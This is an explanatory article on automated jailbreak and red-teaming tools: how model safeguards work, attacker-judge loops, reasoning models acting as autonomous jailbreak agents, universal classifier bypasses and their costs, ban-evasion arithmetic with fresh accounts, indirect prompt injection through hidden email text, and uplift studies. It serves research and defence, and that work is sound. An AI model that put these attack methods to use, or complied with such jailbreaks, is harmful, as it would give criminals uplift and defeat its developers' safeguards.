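# Dual-use risks of automated jailbreak and red-teaming tools: cybercrime, disinformation and public trust in AI

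## Jailbreaks, red teaming and dual use

An automated jailbreak tool generates and tests inputs to an AI model, with little or no human work, until one gets the model to do something its developer meant to prevent. Companies and researchers build these tools to find weaknesses and fix them, but fraudsters and propagandists can use them too, so people in the field call them dual use. The tools mostly target large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model that can explain chemistry or write code for a student can do the same for someone who intends harm, so developers add safeguards, including training to refuse, filters, limits on access, and monitoring of what users do.

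### How a model comes to refuse

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual stages of training a language model in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The developer first trains the model to predict text, using a huge quantity of it from the internet, and the model picks up many abilities, including some that nobody wanted. The developer then trains it on example answers of the kind a good assistant would give. Finally, people compare answers and mark which they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer uses the predictions as a score while training the language model further. Engineers call this last stage reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the raters reliably prefer a refusal to a recipe for a bomb, the model learns to refuse. The information about explosives mostly remains in the model, and attackers try to extract it.

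Developers also use adversarial training, in which they build jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, rates this as effective but limited, because developers need a concrete example of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep producing new jailbreaks.

Classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block harmful ones, add a layer of protection outside that training. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a January 2026 post from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports that the company's first set of classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also used 23.7% more computing and led to slightly more refusals of harmless questions. In the newer design, a detector that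 needs very little computing screens every conversation by reading the model's internal activity. It passes suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier, which examines the request and answer together because an answer can seem harmless without the question. This design reduced the extra computing to about 1%.

Other safeguards apply to users. Providers monitor accounts and close those that show signs of malicious use, and they can restrict a model to people who have verified their identity. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the full set of safeguards as stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Each safeguard has gaps, but the hope is that no gap runs through all of them.

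### Jailbreaks, and why some always get through

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards. It typically wraps the forbidden request in additional text, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A narrow jailbreak works for one request or a handful, while a universal one works across a wide range. "Do Anything Now", a text that circulated in ChatGPT's early days, was universal because users could attach it to almost any question.

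Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions. In a 2025 report on its stricter safeguards, Anthropic reasoned that a person using a model's guidance to build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works for only one question would therefore be of little help to them.

The distinction had political consequences in June 2026, when researchers at Amazon and several other companies reportedly jailbroke Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, and extracted information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic described the flaw as potentially narrow, but the US Commerce Department responded by barring all foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic then withdrew it from public use and has since released successors. The two sides had no common scale for judging the jailbreak's severity, which Anthropic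 acknowledged when it proposed one.

No known safeguard stops every jailbreak. NIST describes two weaknesses in training that partly explain why. A model's general training covers far more ground than its safety training, so the model can interpret some inputs that resemble nothing it was trained to refuse. Developers also train models both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and a skilled attacker can exploit conflicts between these aims.

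Reingold, Rothblum and colleagues (2025) proved that some language models cannot be protected by any efficient prompt filter, because an attacker can easily construct harmful prompts that no filter running in reasonable time can distinguish from harmless ones. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), goes somewhat further than this theorem, which leaves open how hard any particular commercial product is to break.

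In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies reported that the team had jailbroken every model it had tried, although one took about ten minutes and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Differences of that size are why many practitioners think about safeguards in terms of how much an attack costs. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), of Microsoft's AI red team, write that a defender should aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain, as in the rest of computer security.

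### Red teaming and its software

Red teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The practice comes from the military and computer security. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) describes how it spread to AI after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities. It required red teaming of companies developing foundation models, the large general-purpose systems underneath most AI products. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to disclose their adversarial testing.

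In AI, "red teaming" has come to mean mostly sending prompts to a model and examining its responses. Practitioners with a background in older kinds of red teaming often object that this leaves out close scrutiny of the people and routines around the system, and Singh and colleagues largely agree.

Prompting is also the part that software can automate. Bullwinkel and colleagues had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, and they found that working entirely by hand had become impractical. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, a tester has to ask it many times to learn how often a failure occurs. In a common automated design, an attacker model writes candidate jailbreaks, the target model answers, and a judge model classifies each answer as harmful or not. The attacker model then uses the result to improve its next attempt. NIST notes that this loop needs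 no human to refine the attempts and requires only query access, meaning the ability to send the target model prompts and read its replies.

Researchers usually report a jailbreak's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, that get an answer judged harmful. Models used as judges handle simple cases such as hate speech well enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues found them less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, and used human specialists for those subjects. An answer that a judge model marks as harmful may therefore be useless to a criminal.

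Several red-teaming toolkits are publicly available. Microsoft's PyRIT supplies sets of prompts, ways of rewriting them, automated attack strategies and scoring. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft released it so that other organisations could find vulnerabilities in their own systems. They acknowledge that it can also be misused, comparing it to a broom that can sweep a floor or hit someone over the head. The makers of garak describe theirs as "a framework for security probing large language models". *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports tests with a third toolkit, HackAgent. Researchers used it to send hundreds of thousands of attempts, covering 7,826 harmful requests, to three Anthropic models. They counted an attempt as successful only when at least four of five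 judge models agreed. The models resisted most of the attacks but not all, a result developers can act on.

### What a jailbreak tool is not

An AI tool for attacking computer networks uses a model to look for security holes in servers and software, whereas a jailbreak tool attacks the model itself. Attackers combine the two when they jailbreak a model to get help breaking into a network, but each also occurs without the other.

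Prompt injection is harder to distinguish from jailbreaking. In what NIST calls indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page, document or email that a model will later read for someone else. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a scammer whose email contains hidden text that makes an assistant summarising the inbox give the user a malicious link. The user is the victim in this case, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The literature does not use the terms consistently. NIST also describes direct prompt injection, in which the user injects the instructions, and Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, objected in 2024 that an earlier edition of the taxonomy wrongly classified jailbreaks as direct prompt injection. Bengio and colleagues use "prompt injection" for inputs designed to get around safeguards, which most people would call jailbreaks.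 Anyone comparing success rates across studies has to check what each study measured.

An uncensored model makes a jailbreak unnecessary for someone seeking harmful help. It starts as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter without its maker monitoring them. Users can retrain the model until it rarely refuses, then share the altered copy. Davies reported much less progress in protecting open-weight models than closed ones. Bengio and colleagues put the gap in ability between the two at less than a year in late 2025. An uncensored model can also be a component of a red-teaming tool, since PyRIT can use one to write its attacks.

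### What "dual use" means

The term "dual use" came out of arms control. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* traces it to a 1993 text on technologies and products that have legitimate applications but might also go into weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 the US National Research Council still defined it as civilian technology with military uses. But the council's report that year was about biological research, and *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* treats that report as the point where concern moved from technologies to the research itself. Miller and Selgelid (2008), in *Ethical and philosophical consideration of the dual-use dilemma in the biological sciences*, gave the standard formulation, that the same piece of research can sometimes be used for harm as well as good.

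A loose definition of dual use covers nearly everything, including scissors. The philosopher Forge (2009) narrowed the term in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*. The harmful use must be more than a theoretical possibility. There must be a sufficient risk that someone will use the item to do harm, or a group that intends to, and this can change with time and place. The harmful use also must not be the item's main purpose. Something with only bad uses may need strict control, but it is not dual use because it poses no dilemma. Forge had weapons in mind. Applied to AI, the definition makes a thing dual use if its main purpose is legitimate and there is a real risk, given the people around and what they want, that someone will use it to do serious harm.

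Knowledge can be dual-use, as can tools such as programs that generate jailbreaks. For instance, while testing Microsoft's Phi-3 models, Bullwinkel and colleagues observed that the larger ones followed instructions better, and that this may also make a model easier to jailbreak. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) argues that such knowledge creates a problem exactly when three conditions hold: someone is considering a project likely to create or spread the knowledge; the knowledge has both morally desirable and undesirable uses; and the risk of undesirable use is high enough to make it unclear whether going ahead is permissible.

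Forge points out that a failure to restrict the supply of an object need not be permanent, but knowledge of how to make a weapon cannot be taken back once it is released. Software falls between the two because it is a tool that can be copied for free, which makes a published program almost as hard to recall as an idea.

Misuse is an act, which *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* defines as any unethical or malicious application of research. A tool can be dual use for years before anyone misuses it, and people misuse many ordinary products, such as email, that no one would classify as dual use.

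### Three test cases

A benchmark of harmful requests is a fixed list of requests that a safe model should decline, which researchers give to several models to compare the results. The list gives a malicious reader questions but no answers and no way to get them. An attacker could use it to measure how well a jailbreak works, but the mere possibility of a bad use does not meet Forge's condition. A benchmark alone is therefore at most a borderline case. That would change if the file also contained working jailbreaks or the answers they produced.

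A published attack program fits the definition of dual use much better. *Red-TTT* (2026) presents a method for automated jailbreaking and describes such methods as "inherently dual-use" in its ethics statement. The researchers offer it for authorised safety testing, report success only in aggregate and redact operational details. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) acknowledges the same risk but argues that, on balance, access to such tools helps developers build less vulnerable systems. Both programs have a clear legitimate purpose. Whether they meet the rest of the definition depends mainly on whether malicious people could run them and would gain by doing so. A stated purpose cannot settle that, because published code works the same way for every user.

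The security company Group-IB reports that sellers on dark-web forums offer jailbreak services for $50–200 a month. Such a business can be a wrapper service, which resells access to another company's model, often with a jailbreak built in. A service that sells bypasses to criminals is a harmful product with no legitimate main purpose, so it is not dual use by Forge's definition. Its method may still have come from published research. If a firm sold the same attacks to companies that test their own models, its product would be dual use, even if the code were identical.

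### The argument in five claims

Calling a tool dual use means that its risks are worth weighing. Critics of automated jailbreak tools go further and argue that the tools do more harm than good. Their conclusion depends on five claims. The first four must all be true for the tools to cause serious harm, and the fifth is that this harm outweighs the benefit.

1. The tools make bypassing safeguards cheaper. An attacker who has the software needs less time, money or skill than one who works by hand.
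2. Malicious people obtain and use them. Criminals and propagandists find the software, manage to run it, and choose it over the methods they already have.
3. A bypass gives them something they could not get otherwise. This is a claim about uplift, meaning what a person can do with a tool beyond what the same person could do with the best alternative, whether that is an uncensored model, a search engine or a hired expert.
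4. This turns into harm at scale. The added ability leads to more fraud and more break-ins, or to more effective influence operations (organised, covert attempts to sway public opinion), and it does so despite the other obstacles between an answer on a screen and a victim.
5. The defensive benefit does not outweigh it. Developers who use the tools to find and repair weaknesses prevent less harm than attackers cause with them.

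## What automation changes for an attacker

The first of the five claims is that automated tools make it cheaper to get past a model's safeguards. Someone who jailbreaks by hand has to think up each attempt, read the reply and decide what to try next. An automated tool does all this for as long as its user will pay for queries, which cost about a twentieth of a cent each in one attack on commercial safeguards. The need for skill is harder to remove than the labour, because somebody has to build a tool that searches well.

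### Reasoning models as attackers

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested whether an off-the-shelf model could supply the skill that jailbreaking requires. The study set four reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, against nine target models. Each attacker model received written instructions and one of 70 harmful requests from seven areas, including cybercrime, poison and self-harm. It then had ten turns to talk the target into complying, without human intervention. Three judge models rated every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow. The paper reports a success rate of 97.14% and concludes that jailbreaking has become inexpensive and accessible to non-experts.

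That figure is 68 requests out of 70. A request counted as a success if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a top-scoring reply at any point, so each request had 360 chances. Individual replies rarely scored that high, with rates ranging from 2.31% for drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime. The paper states its definition of success, but others repeat the number without it. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated to cover newer work, gives 97.14% as the attackers' "overall success rate", which a reader would naturally take to mean the chance that an attack works.

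An attacker usually wants answers from one particular model, and the targets varied widely in how often they gave top-scoring replies. Claude 4 Sonnet gave them to two of the 70 requests (2.86%), Llama 3.1 70B and o4-mini to about a third, GPT-4o to 61.43%, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B to 71.43%, and DeepSeek-V3 to 90%. These are already the best results from four attacker models. Among those attackers, DeepSeek-R1 got a top score from at least one target on 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on 12.86%, partly because it kept revealing its plan to the target. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

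Two control experiments suggest that the attacker model's reasoning mattered. When the researchers put the requests directly to the targets, even DeepSeek-V3, the most compliant, gave top-scoring answers to only about 4% of them. When they used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker, four of 900 replies reached the top score.

The conclusion about non-experts goes further than the evidence. Attacker models that received only a brief order to jailbreak the target appeared unable to do it. The researchers developed their longer instructions through extensive pretesting, and those instructions suggested most of the persuasive tactics the attackers used. Experts therefore did the skilled work once, and the models repeated it in 2,520 conversations. Someone who obtained the instructions could probably run the attack with little expertise, but the researchers withheld them.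 The study also had no comparison group of people working by hand. As a simple countermeasure, the researchers added a fixed safety reminder to every message the target received, and only five of 900 messages from DeepSeek-R1 then led to a top-scoring reply. They did not test whether the reminder made the models less useful.

The attacker model does not need to be large, either. The same survey describes attacker models with about a billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, that learned by trial and error to jailbreak much bigger models.

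### The record on hardened models

Developers put their heaviest safeguards on a few subjects, chiefly biological and chemical weapons and, more recently, cyberattacks. Davies reported that testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were barely more resistant than weaker ones, and Davies attributed the gains in resistance to developers' engineering work on safeguards.

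*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reports one of the best results for defenders. Anthropic offered red teamers bounties for a single jailbreak that would make Claude answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each at least half as fully as an unguarded model would. Nobody succeeded in about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. One jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find, got adequate answers to more than five of the eight questions. Red teamers found serious flaws about a quarter as often per attempt as with the previous generation of classifiers, but this rate is imprecise because it is based on a single discovery.

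People did that red teaming, but automation may have been decisive when experts broke an intermediate version of the classifiers. That version also held out against the bounty participants through 569,000 queries. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the first fully automated attack known to produce universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers, appeared a month later. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report that the attack cost $330 and took 660,000 queries against those classifiers. Against the classifier that screened requests to OpenAI's GPT-5, it cost $210 and took 800,000 queries. According to the UK AI Security Institute, where the work took place, more than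 3,700 hours of human red teaming had previously produced only one fully successful attack on Anthropic's defence.

Those sums leave out most of the expense. Specialists spent months developing the attack, which targeted only the classifiers. To overcome the model's own refusals, the team used a jailbreak that humans had already found. The team also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, whereas Davies and colleagues note that the search sets off the classifiers many times and would probably get an ordinary account closed. They also note that Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. Automation had made the search cheap for people able to build the tool, but once anyone has a universal jailbreak, reusing it or passing it on costs almost nothing.

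Expert testers have jailbroken later models quickly. In April 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, although OpenAI had described the model's safeguards as its strongest to date. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem. According to CNAS, the institute needed hours to find a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew in June, and days to extend it to long tasks. CNAS presents these results as part of a new era that Boundary Point Jailbreaking opened, but it does not show that the testers used that method.

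Fable 5 held up better in other tests. SC Media reports that a public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work, but produced no universal jailbreak and only two that worked for specific tasks. In Anthropic's own automated red teaming, the attacker had 400 turns and could go back and retry whenever the model blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic added that most of these tasks were simple and that it had not yet seen a success on more complex and realistic ones. The Fable 5 *System Card* (2026) concludes that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

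Expertise and access probably explain much of the gap between the bounty hunters and the institute. OpenAI says that in earlier work on biosecurity safeguards it gave the institute unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and a view of its monitoring models' reasoning. It also switched off some protections and enforcement during testing. An ordinary criminal has none of these advantages. If the later tests ran on similar terms, six hours is how long an expert needs with that access and with nobody trying to ban them.

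According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, as relayed by the security vendor Penligent, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the institute expected more red teaming to uncover similar ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. Software is well suited to trying out such combinations.

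OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also used intensive automated red teaming to find universal jailbreaks and extend its defences to cover them, which is how the makers of these tools hope they will be used. The refusal figures come from the company's own tests, and an attacker who developed a new jailbreak against Astra might succeed more often.

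### Answers that only look harmful

A success rate depends on who judges what counts as a success, and people do not always agree. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. The models researchers use as judges can also be lenient.

Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tested five common types of automated judge on 154 answers that looked harmful but contained errors the models had made deliberately. The judges passed between 57% and 96% of these answers as successful jailbreaks. The researchers' own method, which splits an answer into steps, checks each step against web sources and then checks their order, still passed 42%.

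This method rejected 22.1%, 34.7% and 51.0% of the sampled answers that three public benchmarks had labelled as successes, and none from a fourth. The samples were small, between 49 and 77 answers, and a rejection means only that an AI-based method disagreed with the original label. An answer that passes may still not be useful, since a spot check found that the method had accepted instructions as vague as "tighten until secure".

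A lenient judge does little damage in a developer's red teaming, where any answer to a request for a weapon is a failure worth fixing, but it is a practical problem for an attacker. An automated tool keeps whatever its judge scores highly, so with a lenient judge it will collect convincing nonsense. Wu and colleagues put the cost of their more careful checking at about $200 per 1,000 answers, which is hundreds of times the price of the same number of queries in the Boundary Point attack. Automation has made attempts very cheap, but checking whether an answer is right still costs much more, and a person with little expertise is the least able to tell.

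### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model may also answer less well than it could. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss. Bomb instructions are hard to grade, so the researchers made models refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions, jailbroke them, and marked the answers. They defined the tax as the share of accuracy that the jailbreak costs, counting only the questions that the jailbroken model answered:

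tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

A model that normally gets 90% of questions right and gets 45% right when jailbroken pays a tax of 50%.

The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, reached 92% in the experiments. It was highest for automated attacks in which one model keeps rewriting the request until another accepts it, while some simpler jailbreaks reduced accuracy by almost nothing. A jailbreak's success rate was a poor guide to the quality of the answers. Against Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. In one example, a jailbroken model gave a detailed solution to a problem about smuggled cargo but got 7 kilograms instead of 20.

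Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks, of a type that had beaten Anthropic's earlier classifiers, made Claude Opus 4 less accurate on a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly, but it scored 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Guessing would give about 25%.

Newer models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Much of the difference comes from jailbreaks that put the question in code, which weaker models often fail to decipher. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning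 and 12.0% on the one that relied most on recall.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it also got past Anthropic's latest classifier 92–100% of the time, depending on the model. Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got past the classifier, and complex codes that did reduced the models' accuracy by roughly a third. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on this loss of accuracy when they argue that a model is safe. Their finding is easier to believe because they work at Anthropic, which would benefit from the opposite result.

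Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from size when they compared Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, but the two teams used different models and attacks. None of the 28 jailbreaks needed a language model to construct it, so the study that tested them does not show whether strong models still lose much performance when an attacker model rewrites the request. The loss may also persist in longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, a selection of the jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 on an agent task by 40% on average. Someone who wants a model to carry out an intrusion might therefore lose more performance than someone who wants a question answered.

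### Bans and repeated attempts

An automated search usually needs many attempts. If the model is hosted on the provider's computers, the provider can see the failed attempts and close the account.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failure brings a ban with probability b. An attempt can end in success, with probability p, or in failure and a ban, with probability (1 − p)b. Otherwise the attacker fails without a ban and is back at the start. Only a success or a ban ends the process, so the chance of succeeding before a ban is

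p / (p + (1 − p)b)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01) and the provider never bans anyone (b = 0), the attacker is certain to succeed eventually, with a 95% chance of doing so within about 300 attempts. If each failed attempt carries a 5% chance of a ban (b = 0.05), the chance of ever succeeding falls to 0.01 / 0.0595, or about 17%, and the attacker makes about 17 attempts on average before succeeding or being banned.

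| Chance of a ban after each failure (b) | Success before a ban, p = 0.01 | Success before a ban, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 84% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 51% |
| 0.20 | 5% | 21% |

The formula does not include speed, so a tool that only makes the same attempts faster gets its user banned sooner. Better attempts help a great deal, as the right-hand column shows. Fresh accounts also help. With a 17% chance of success per account, an attacker would need about six accounts on average, so the protection amounts to roughly the expense and trouble of opening six accounts, unless the provider can tell that they belong to the same person.

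The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p and b stay constant, but neither assumption holds in practice. Automated tools learn from failures, so p can rise. It can also be zero if the model resists every version of an attack the tool can produce, in which case more attempts don't help. The risk of a ban probably grows as an account collects warnings. OpenAI says it has trained Astra to adjust to users flagged as potentially high risk, which should lower p for someone who has already failed a few times.

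The assumption of independence does not hold for the Boundary Point attack, because each query builds on earlier ones, but a similar calculation is possible. If every query carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of a ban, a single account would survive 660,000 queries about once in 700 tries. An attacker who could continue from a new account after each ban would finish the same search after six or seven bans on average. To stop this, the provider would have to recognise the search itself, whichever accounts it came from, so the UK AI Security Institute recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across traffic.

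For hosted models with strong safeguards, the first claim holds for specialists whom the provider has agreed not to ban. None of the tests described here covered people with little expertise using an automated tool through ordinary accounts, which is the case that matters most for crime. The claim is more plausible for models with weaker safeguards, because p is higher and an attacker may need only a few attempts.

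A downloaded model has no account to close, so b is zero. Nobody else sees the failed attempts, and the developer cannot fix a copy on someone else's computer. If p stays above zero, an automated tool will eventually succeed, and the attacker pays only for computing. Davies reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Automation clearly helps attackers against these models, but the benefit is smaller because they can instead use an uncensored version, which needs no jailbreak.

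## How much harm a jailbreak adds

The third claim is that a jailbreak gives a malicious person uplift, something they could not get from the best substitute within reach. One way to measure it is as the difference between two chances:

uplift = chance of success with the jailbroken model − chance of success with the best substitute

If a fraudster would succeed 30% of the time with the jailbroken model and 28% of the time with an uncensored one, the jailbreak adds two percentage points, even if the fraudster would almost never succeed without AI. Some studies instead report the ratio of the two chances, which can look alarming when both are tiny. An increase from one in a thousand to three in a thousand, for example, triples the chance of success. Saved time and money also count as uplift, though comparing success rates leaves them out.

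The uplift from a jailbreak depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in very widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been grave because it would have opened a way into a vast number of servers. Someone who jailbreaks a model to get the same output today gains nothing, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

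An estimate of uplift needs a date because uplift changes over time. It usually falls as free tools improve, but it can rise, for instance when police shut down a criminal service that had been the best substitute.

A study that compares a chatbot with a search engine measures what the model adds. The jailbreak adds less than that if another model will give the same help without being jailbroken.

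### Plausibility, performance and observed use

In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) separate three questions about any feared misuse of an AI system. Plausibility is whether the system could serve the harmful purpose even once. Performance is how well it does so, including how reliable, cheap and easy it is compared with the alternatives. Observed use is whether people actually use it that way.

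Most jailbreak research examines whether misuse is plausible. A high attack success rate does not show whether the answers were better than a web search. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The exercise drew attention from policymakers and journalists, but it had not tested whether the chatbot was better than Google. Later studies that made such comparisons gave a less clear picture of the threat.

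The third claim is about performance, which should be judged against a realistic alternative. In cybersecurity, Goldstein and Sastry suggest comparing an AI system with specialised software, one person using that software, or a large team using it. Human experts are the relevant comparison if the worry is that an AI system will carry out whole attacks by itself, while a narrow skill, such as generating inputs that make a program crash, should be compared with existing software for that job. An expensive and unreliable system that writes malware no better than what criminals already have poses little threat, even though the misuse is technically possible.

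Performance tests use stand-ins for real offenders, because it would be unethical for researchers to give a propaganda agency a new model in order to study the effects. Real offenders may also have goals that the testers never considered. For example, US government analysts in the 1980s feared that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the problem that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

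Observing how people use AI can correct such mistakes, but only after the fact, and people who misuse AI try to hide it. A lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody is misusing AI.

### A trial with 153 novices

Controlled measurements of uplift are rare because they are slow and expensive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience, to work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the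 second group had roughly the access that a good jailbreak would give.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus in the study, which laboratories use to carry genes into cells, is not known to cause disease. Nobody gave the participants a protocol or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

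The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did slightly worse, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner on average. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis devised afterwards, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which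 would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

The chat records suggest that the models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong when participants needed help with assembly. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The AI group came to trust its models less over the weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

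The trial does not rule out substantial uplift. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But the pooled estimate makes an improvement of more than 2.6 times unlikely for a typical task. The trial left out some of the work of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and gave participants only four hours of training in using AI. Models have improved a lot since the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

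A second study found much larger gains on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices spent up to 13 hours on written and computational problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with access to several language models did significantly better on nearly all the tasks than those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on several tests.

The two results are compatible if the main obstacle in a laboratory is practical skill. A jailbreak supplies text, so it helps most when text is what a person lacks. Computer crime has no laboratory stage, and an attacker can often test code within minutes. The laboratory result is therefore a poor guide to cyberattacks, where an equally capable model could help an attacker more.

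### When other jailbreaks already exist

An attacker can use an older jailbreak instead of a new one. In the ethics statement for *GPTFUZZER*, a program that generates jailbreaks automatically, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) called the incremental harm of their findings "currently minimal", mainly because handwritten jailbreaks already worked well. They added that their methods were straightforward and that any dedicated team could do something similar.

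This argument is sound for a model with many known jailbreaks, because one more changes little for an attacker who already has several. But it depends on easy jailbreaks still existing, and some models no longer have them. According to ITPro, Anthropic reported at the launch of Claude Fable 5 that outside red-teaming organisations had failed to find a universal jailbreak. The first universal jailbreak for such a model would give an attacker everything its safeguards had blocked.

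Developers fix the jailbreaks they learn about, so an attacker with one old jailbreak may lose it at the next update. With a working search tool, the attacker can look for another. A tool can therefore add harm even when the jailbreaks it finds today are no better than those already in circulation.

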